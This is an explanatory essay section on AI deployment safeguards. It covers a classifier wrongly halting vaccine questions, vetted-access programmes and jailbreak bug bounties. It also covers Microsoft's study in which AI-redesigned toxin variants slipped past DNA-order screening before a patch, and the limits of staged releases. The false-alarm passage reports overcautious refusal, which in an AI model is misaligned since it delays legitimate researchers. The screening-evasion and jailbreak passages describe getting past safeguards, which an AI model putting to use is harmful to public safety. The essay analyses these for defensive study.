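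False alarms can also delay answers to medical questions. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a post on a programmers' forum, the user pell described Claude stopping a conversation about a vaccine and offering to continue with an older model, Sonnet 4. Another user pointed out that researchers openly discuss vaccine design in published papers. We can't tell from one post how common such false alarms are, but vaccine researchers and would-be attackers ask about the same germs, so a strict classifier is bound to stop some researchers. The delay would do the most harm in an outbreak, when they need answers quickly.

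An older model's answer is better than none, so a false alarm does less harm. But it doesn't help much if the older model couldn't solve the researcher's problem in the first place.

### Vetted users and private reports

A developer can avoid some of these refusals by finding out who is asking. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and for Fable 5.1 it set up a biology access programme with the US government. Such a programme lowers the rate of harmful disclosures because far fewer of the people who receive sensitive answers want to misuse them.

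Vetting favours large institutions that have the right paperwork and are based in the right country. After the shutdown in June 2026, the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. Criminals continue to attack foreign hospitals during such delays. Vetting also can't exclude everyone who might do harm. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, who might well have passed.

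Outsiders will find faults whatever the developer does, so it helps if they tell the developer first. Anthropic has opened a programme for people who find ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards to report them through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Companies often pay for such reports, as OpenAI paid Parameter, which rewards the finder for keeping quiet until the repair is ready.

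A channel for reporting jailbreaks is probably the cheapest protection in this section, but the company has to employ people to read the reports, many of which will be wrong, and act on the good ones. NBC News and Mindgard each reported jailbreaks privately, then waited more than a month without seeing a fix.

### A repair that came before publication

In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI protein-design tools could disguise a known toxin from the software that screens DNA orders. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the disguise to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. The altered toxin might still work, but the software might no longer recognise the DNA that encodes it.

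Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested this by simulation, without making any toxins. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the screening software did not reliably catch them (WBHM, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*).

Before publishing, the researchers took the problem to the companies that make DNA and those that write the screening software, because publishing at once would have told everyone how to get past the screening. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work, after which they distributed a patch to DNA companies around the world. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the first technical report, which Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) date to 27 October 2023 in *The Paraphrase Project*.

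During the work, the team had to decide whom to tell. Jake Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, argued that there was no point in keeping the secret from people who could already repeat the experiment within a few hours. The team could tell them and still keep the details from everyone else.

The patched tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer models predicted were most likely to work, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. These predictions could be wrong, so some of the 3% that got through might be harmless, and some variants left out of the count might be dangerous.

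Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, later tested whether someone could evade the patched software by ordering a gene in short pieces. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins into about 700,000 pieces. Two of the four tools performed well unchanged. The third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Apart from the natural originals, the team included only variants that at least three of the tools could already recognise whole, so we can't learn much from the experiment about the missing 3%.

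The 2026 follow-up also warns that the patch won't work indefinitely. The software checks whether sequences resemble known ones, and better design tools may one day produce working proteins that hardly resemble anything known. Laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that this is difficult with current tools. Software that predicts a protein's function even when its sequence is unfamiliar isn't ready for use.

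Secrecy made the research harder for other scientists to check. The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* first rejected the paper because its description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. Horvitz then funded a non-profit organisation to assess each person who asks for the details and decide how much to share, an arrangement *Science* had never used before. The data from the follow-up are also available only on request, through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. If the assessors wrongly approve an applicant, they can't get the data back.

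The approach worked here because an attacker who orders DNA has to go through a company, and a fairly small number of companies could install the patch. The patch protects those companies even against people who thought of the same trick independently. It doesn't protect a supplier that never installed it or doesn't screen its orders.

### How much can a company learn from a gradual release?

All these measures require someone to foresee the fault, and developers often can't. In two posts from early 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* and *Our approach to AI safety*, OpenAI argued that no amount of laboratory testing can predict every way people will use or abuse a system. It said a company should therefore release new systems cautiously to a growing group of people, watch what goes wrong and improve the safeguards. It also argued that gradual change gives society time to adapt. This approach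 is clearly right for a chatbot that is rude or bad at arithmetic, because the company can learn from small mistakes and correct them.

When a company learns of a fault from its first disclosures, the people affected can't get their information back. Starting small still helps them as a group, because it reduces the rate of disclosures, r, and often the exposure window, T. If a fault exposes one file for every thousand days of use, a trial with 1,000 people will expose about one file a day. The company should notice within a month, after about 30 disclosures. If it had started with 10 million people, the same fault would have exposed about 10,000 files a day.

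A month-long trial with 1,000 people can miss a rare fault. If the fault exposes one file for every million days of use, there is a 97% chance that the trial exposes none. If the company then opens the assistant to 10 million daily users, the fault will expose about ten files a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once before release, the company would need about three million days of use, which would take 1,000 people more than eight years.

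Some faults rarely appear in a small trial. ChatGPT's data leak in March 2023 depended on many people sharing the same connections, so a trial with a few hundred users might never have produced it. Updates can also be rolled out gradually, and OpenAI might have exposed fewer subscribers if it had first made that day's server change on a small share of its servers. Trials also turn up fewer jailbreaks, because the most persistent attackers are seldom among the users invited.

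Feedback from real use is also lopsided. Someone whose question about a lab result is refused will complain, often in public, while someone who gets a recipe for poison will keep quiet. A company that adjusts its safeguards in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them. OpenAI's decision to lower GPT-5's biological risk rating fits this pattern, though complaints may not have caused it, and Anthropic may have been right to loosen its biology safeguards in August. But both companies need another way to find dangerous answers, such as paid testers or regular searches of their own records.

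Companies can find some faults without risking real secrets. An insurer, for example, could fill its assistant with invented customers and let a few thousand volunteers use it. If one volunteer sees the invented epilepsy diagnosis assigned to another, the engineers have found a fault without exposing anyone's real records. Invented files are tidier than real ones, so the test would miss some faults. The insurer could then connect the assistant to opening hours and price lists before adding medical files.

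A developer can take an open-weight model through these stages only while the model runs on the developer's own servers. After publishing the weights, the developer can't reduce the number of users if something goes wrong.
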